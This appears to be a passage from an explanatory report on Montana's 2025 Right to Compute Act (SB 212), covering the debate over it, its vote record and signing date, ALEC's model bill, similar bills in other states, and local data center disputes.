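The only named critic in the early coverage is Eric Gastfriend, executive director of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which calls for AI rules that protect the public while supporting competition. He called the right-to-compute idea "deeply out of touch" in a statement to Pluribus News. He argued that polls overwhelmingly show support for "some rules of the road" and that lawmakers shouldn't act too late or not at all, as they did with social media.

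The polls are weak evidence against this bill, because someone can want some rules for AI and also want the government to justify them. Zolnikov co-sponsored several such rules. The comparison with social media is a more serious objection. Strict scrutiny tends to delay restrictions, because it is hard to show that one is "demonstrably necessary" before the harm has happened. By the time the evidence is good, millions of people may depend on the product.

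Barkley answered objections of this kind in December 2025, in an article for the James Madison Institute. He argued that a right to compute isn't a hands-off approach, because the law "merely forbids broad, preemptive bans on tools" and leaves the state free to pursue fraud, harassment and safety risks. He pointed to the listed interests as proof. But the act's test applies to more than bans. A modest licensing rule would also have to pass it, although it would have a better chance than a total prohibition.

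Barkley was also less reassuring when he wrote to people who already liked the idea. In the October letter, the Abundance Institute urged Ohio's lawmakers to copy Montana's definition of a compelling interest, so that the right would stay protected "except in truly extraordinary circumstances". It warned that looser wording could let regulators justify wide-ranging restrictions in the name of safety or convenience. The claim that the act leaves ordinary regulation possible is hard to reconcile with the letter's claim that it permits restrictions only in extraordinary circumstances, which is closer to how lawyers usually understand strict scrutiny.

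The act is still milder than Barkley's principle. In the March commentary he rejected limits based on "hypothetical risks", but the act lets governments prevent data center nuisances before they start. It also recognizes a government interest in risk policies for infrastructure, which are entirely about accidents that haven't happened. Gastfriend's objection therefore applies mainly to new kinds of harm that nobody thought to list. Supporters accept some delay in addressing those harms to avoid banning useful things by mistake, but Gastfriend doesn't think this justifies the delay.

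Barkley also addressed the complaint that it is too early to write protections for a technology nobody fully understands, replying that the First Amendment protected speech long before the internet. That is a good reason to think old rights can cover new technology, but it also raises the question of why Montana needed a new statute. In March he said that the right may already be implied, but that the wave of AI bills made it necessary to spell it out.

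### Does the act protect companies more than people?

Later criticism focused more on data centers than on AI risk. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports that unnamed critics warn such laws could mainly benefit large corporations by limiting what states and local governments can do about those companies' projects. It also reports that the laws are appearing as Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI spend billions on AI infrastructure, and that local opposition has led Google and Microsoft to withdraw some proposals in Wisconsin and Indiana.

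Timing alone is weak evidence of purpose. Gizmodo also points to a near-identical model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council, but according to Barkley's citation, the council adopted it on August 11, 2025, four months after Montana's governor signed SB 212.

The act's text supports the critics' point that it protects companies of any size, including those that run data centers. It protects use by a resource's "owner or invitees" and doesn't require the owner to be an individual, though a city might argue that only "citizens" have the rights that section 3 mentions. Lawmakers could have written the act more narrowly. Arizona's HB 2342, enacted the same month, only stops local governments from restricting an individual's use of computing power at home, according to MultiState.

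Supporters don't really deny that data centers benefit from the law. In his December article, Barkley gives this as a reason to pass such laws, arguing that a state that looks friendly to innovation should attract more data center investment, along with new jobs and a better power grid. He also expects entrepreneurs, universities and small firms to gain from knowing that the state won't ban their tools in advance. The two sides therefore agree on much of the likely effect but disagree about whether a town should want it.

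The benefit to individuals is less clear. Barkley's examples of governments restricting access to computing come from Britain, China and President Biden's executive order, and a Montana statute can't affect any of them. His best example is US proposals to make people verify their identity before using an app store or buying a smartphone. If a Montana agency imposed such a rule, the act would give an ordinary phone owner a real argument against it.

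That person would still have to get the argument before a judge. The act contains no complaint procedure, and the October letter suggested that Ohio include one, with steps for citizens and companies ranging from informal talks with a regulator to a formal appeal. Without one, the right is worth more to a company with a data center at stake, which can afford to sue, than to someone with a few noisy servers in a garage, who probably can't unless a legal group takes the case for free.

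The nuisance exception gives neighbors some protection, mainly from noise. It does little about electricity bills, the concern in Gizmodo's headline. Zolnikov has since turned to that problem. Szpaller (2026) reported in *Lawmakers don't want ratepayers saddled with data center costs* that an interim committee he chairs unanimously advanced a draft bill in September 2026 to keep power customers from paying for data centers' costs. NorthWestern Energy, the state's largest public utility, criticized the draft, and Zolnikov said it still needed work. The draft fits his plan of permitting first and restricting later, and it suggests he didn't intend SB 212 to give data centers everything they might want. But it is still only a draft, and the earliest regular session that could pass it begins in 2027.

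## How did the votes go, and when did the bill become law?

SB 212 won all six of its recorded votes, the first four unanimously. The only opposition came on the House floor, where nearly every Democrat voted no. The totals in the table come from LegiScan, and the party splits come from *Senate Bill 212*, a page of Montana Free Press' bill tracker (Olness and Dietrich, 2025).

| Date (2025) | Vote | Yes–no | Republicans | Democrats |
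|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 25 | Senate committee, pass as amended | 13–0 | Not listed | Not listed |
| February 28 | Senate, second reading | 50–0 | 32–0 | 18–0 |
| March 1 | Senate, third reading | 50–0 | 32–0 | 18–0 |
| March 21 | House committee, concur | 20–0 | 12–0 | 8–0 |
| March 27 | House, second reading | 61–39 | 58–0 | 3–39 |
| March 28 | House, third reading | 61–38, one absent | 58–0 | 3–38 |

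The 58 Republican votes alone were enough to pass the bill in the House despite the Democrats' opposition.

### The House Democrats' reversal

The House Business and Labor Committee approved the bill on March 21, with all eight of its Democrats in favor. Six days later, only three House Democrats voted for it and the other 39 voted against it, so at least five of the eight committee members must have changed sides. At least 31 of the Democrats who voted no were not on the committee and were voting on the bill for the first time.

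The House did not amend the bill, and LegiScan's log lists enrolling right after the final House vote. Most House Democrats therefore rejected the same text that all 18 Senate Democrats and then the committee's Democrats had approved, so a change in wording can't explain the split.

The reason for the reversal is unknown. No news report seems to cover the March 27 floor debate or quote a Democrat explaining a vote on the bill. The legislature's roll calls should identify the three who voted yes, and a recording of the debate would be the best place to look for the others' reasons. All 58 Republicans voted on March 28, so the member who missed that vote was also a Democrat.

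### Was the support bipartisan?

Barkley wrote for the James Madison Institute in December 2025 that the signing came "after strong bipartisan votes". Barkley and Chinault likewise say the bill "passed with broad bipartisan support". This fits the Senate votes and the House committee vote, but not the House floor, where 93% of Democrats voted no on second reading. Across both chambers, most Democrats voted against the bill on third reading, with 38 opposed and 21 in favor.

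Chinault was more careful in *Testimony in Support of HB 1124*, telling New Hampshire lawmakers that Montana's bill "passed unanimously in the Senate" and became law. Both statements are true, but they leave out the House vote, which split almost entirely along party lines.

### Signing and effective date

The bill went to enrolling on March 28 and came back two days later. The Senate president signed it on April 2 and the Speaker of the House on April 8, and the legislature sent it to Gianforte the same day. He signed it on April 16, about two days before it would have become law without his signature.

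The act took effect immediately because section 10 of the enrolled text from the Montana Legislature makes it "effective on passage and approval". Montana statutes ordinarily take effect on October 1. The act was already in force when it received its chapter number on April 17. Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) cites it as chapter 150 of the laws of 2025.

Some reports nevertheless date the signing to April 17. The Haltia.AI press release in Journal of Cyber Policy gives that date. westernmt.news' *Montana Leads the Nation with Groundbreaking Right to Compute Act*, which also appeared on Monday, April 21, says "Last Thursday", which was April 17. It shares the release's unusual abbreviation, "MRTCA", so it probably relied on the release and adds little independent support.

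A third notice may explain the mistake. MLex's *Montana Governor Gianforte signs 'Right to Compute' AI bill* (2025) is time-stamped 21:29 GMT on April 17, mid-afternoon in Montana, and reports that Gianforte "has signed" the bill without giving a day. News of the signing was evidently circulating on April 17, the day the bill received its chapter number, and the release's writer may have mistaken either event for the signing. April 16 is the date to use, because LegiScan and Olness and Dietrich both take it from the legislature's own log. MultiState gives the same date.

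It is not clear what Gianforte thought of the act, since no press release, signing letter or speech of his about SB 212 seems to be available. MLex labels its notice "Official Statement" and refers to an attached file, but its summary doesn't quote him. The quotation at the top of the Haltia.AI release is from New Hampshire representative Keith Ammon, who congratulated Zolnikov and the legislature.

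### A model bill based on Montana's

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) adopted its model Right to Compute Act in August 2025, when Montana's was already law, and the wording confirms that ALEC copied Montana's act. The model includes changes that the Montana Senate committee made in February, such as the broader phrase "protecting the public" and the removal of "fee" from the list of government actions. It also refers to "sections 1 through 7", which fits Montana's numbering but not the model's.

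The protections for computing are practically the same in the two texts, but the model does not include section 4, which requires a risk management policy for AI in critical infrastructure. Despite this difference, the article on the R Street Institute's site and Gizmodo both treat the texts as practically the same.

ALEC's model omits the requirement but still lists "ensuring" such a policy as a compelling government interest, so a state that enacted the model could more easily defend a later law requiring one. ALEC also dropped Montana's definitions of an AI system and a critical infrastructure facility, so a court would have to decide which sites and software the listed interest covers.

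ALEC has since promoted the model in an AI toolkit for state lawmakers. Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* reports that the model is one of the toolkit's seven proposals and that its protection extends to cloud computing and data centers.

### Versions in other states

Montana still had the only right-to-compute act of this kind when Barkley and Chinault surveyed the states in early 2026. The table combines their survey with Gizmodo's report from about the same time. The status of the pending bills may have changed since then.

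| State | Measure | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | CACR 6, a constitutional amendment | Killed in the House |
| New Hampshire | HB 1124, an ordinary statute | Introduced; committee hearing held |
| Ohio | HB 392 | Introduced; several hearings held |
| South Carolina | H. 4657 | Introduced |
| South Dakota | Bill not named | Under consideration |
| Idaho | Bill not named | Failed in committee |

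The two lists don't fully agree. Gizmodo mentions South Dakota but not South Carolina, while Barkley and Chinault do the opposite.

The Ohio and South Carolina bills both require risk management policies for AI-controlled infrastructure. ALEC's model has no such requirement, so the bills' drafters probably worked from Montana's law, at least for that part. The Buckeye Institute, a think tank, testified for Ohio's bill, and another think tank, the Palmetto Promise Institute, has advocated for South Carolina's.

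New Hampshire's HB 1124 adds privacy to property and free expression as constitutional grounds for the right to compute. At the bill's hearing, Ammon had an AI tool testify aloud to the committee. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* urged lawmakers to make New Hampshire the second state, after Montana, to adopt the right.

Chinault told the New Hampshire committee that HB 1124 prevents bans on lawful computing "based solely on scale, energy use, or computational intensity". The bill's legal test is almost the same as Montana's, so his testimony suggests how supporters would like courts to read SB 212. On that reading, a Montana town could not ban a large data center just because it uses a lot of power, but it could still argue that a particular project would demonstrably harm other customers or the grid.

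### What the act has done in Montana

CubCloud AI's case against Missoula seems to be the only lawsuit under the act to have reached the news, and there appears to have been no ruling by early December 2026. Fairbanks quotes a further accusation from the company's lawyer, Dave Roland, that the city targets data centers because "it considers them the wrong type of business". Mere dislike of an industry is not a compelling interest, so if a judge accepted Roland's account of the city's motive, Missoula could lose before the court reached the question of narrow tailoring.

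Elsewhere, the act has mainly affected what officials believe they can do. Yellowstone County, for example, has had doubts about its powers over Quantica Infrastructure's proposed data center near Broadview. The residents' petition there gathered more than 7,000 signatures, according to Vanderby, but Mountain Journal reported that organizers needed 16,560. If that count is close to final, the petition fell far short, regardless of what SB 212 allows.

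In July 2026 the county's commissioners had also voted unanimously to ask a district court whether the proposed ordinance was legal, Drew reported. They did so because of the wind farm ruling, *Treasure County v. Edlund*, not because of the right to compute.

A similar initiative in Butte-Silver Bow County got further. On September 22, 2026, the Montana Supreme Court overturned a lower court ruling that had kept it off the November ballot, according to *Supreme Court puts Butte's data center initiative back on the ballot* (Olness, 2026). The county had already printed its ballots and some voters had returned theirs, so it asked the court how to comply.

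That dispute concerned a different 2025 law, SB 11, so the ruling shouldn't be read as a judgment on SB 212. But an initiative of this kind could raise a new question under SB 212, which defines a government action as a law or other measure "enacted by a government entity". A county could argue that voters, not a government entity, enacted the measure. A developer could reply that the county would enforce it, and that the act would be easy to evade if measures passed by popular vote were exempt.

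Missoula County's one-year moratorium, which applies outside the city, began with a proposal by Krambu, an Idaho company, to put an AI data center using up to 29 megawatts in an old mill at Bonner. The property owner withdrew his support that same week in July, but the commissioners adopted the moratorium anyway. Karen Hughes, the county's planning director, told them that energy and water consumption were the crux of the emergency that justified it. Those concerns fit the act's nuisance example less well than noise does, so a developer challenging the moratorium would probably start with that point. Drew's report on the decision doesn't mention SB 212.

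No state agency is yet known to have applied the act or changed a rule because of it. This is weak evidence about how much the act matters, since an agency that decides not to propose a rule may leave no public record.

### Changes in the 2027 session

A Montana Free Press and Rutgers poll found that nearly three in four registered voters in Montana oppose new data centers in their own communities or neighboring counties (Juhlin, 2026, *New data centers face opposition from registered voters in Montana*). That opposition could pressure lawmakers to loosen the act's limits on local government. But the poll result is about data centers, and some of those voters may still want protection for their own computers.

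Local officials can't assume that the legislature will help them, because it could either give counties clearer powers over data centers or take some away. Before the moratorium vote, Missoula County commissioner Josh Slotnick warned that the legislature has "a proud tradition of undoing what Missoula County has done".

No news report up to early December 2026 seems to describe a draft bill to amend or repeal SB 212. Zolnikov's draft on data center costs deals with electricity customers and, as reported, would not change the right to compute. But a draft can exist for months before anyone writes about it, and SB 212 itself had a drafter four months before Zolnikov introduced it.
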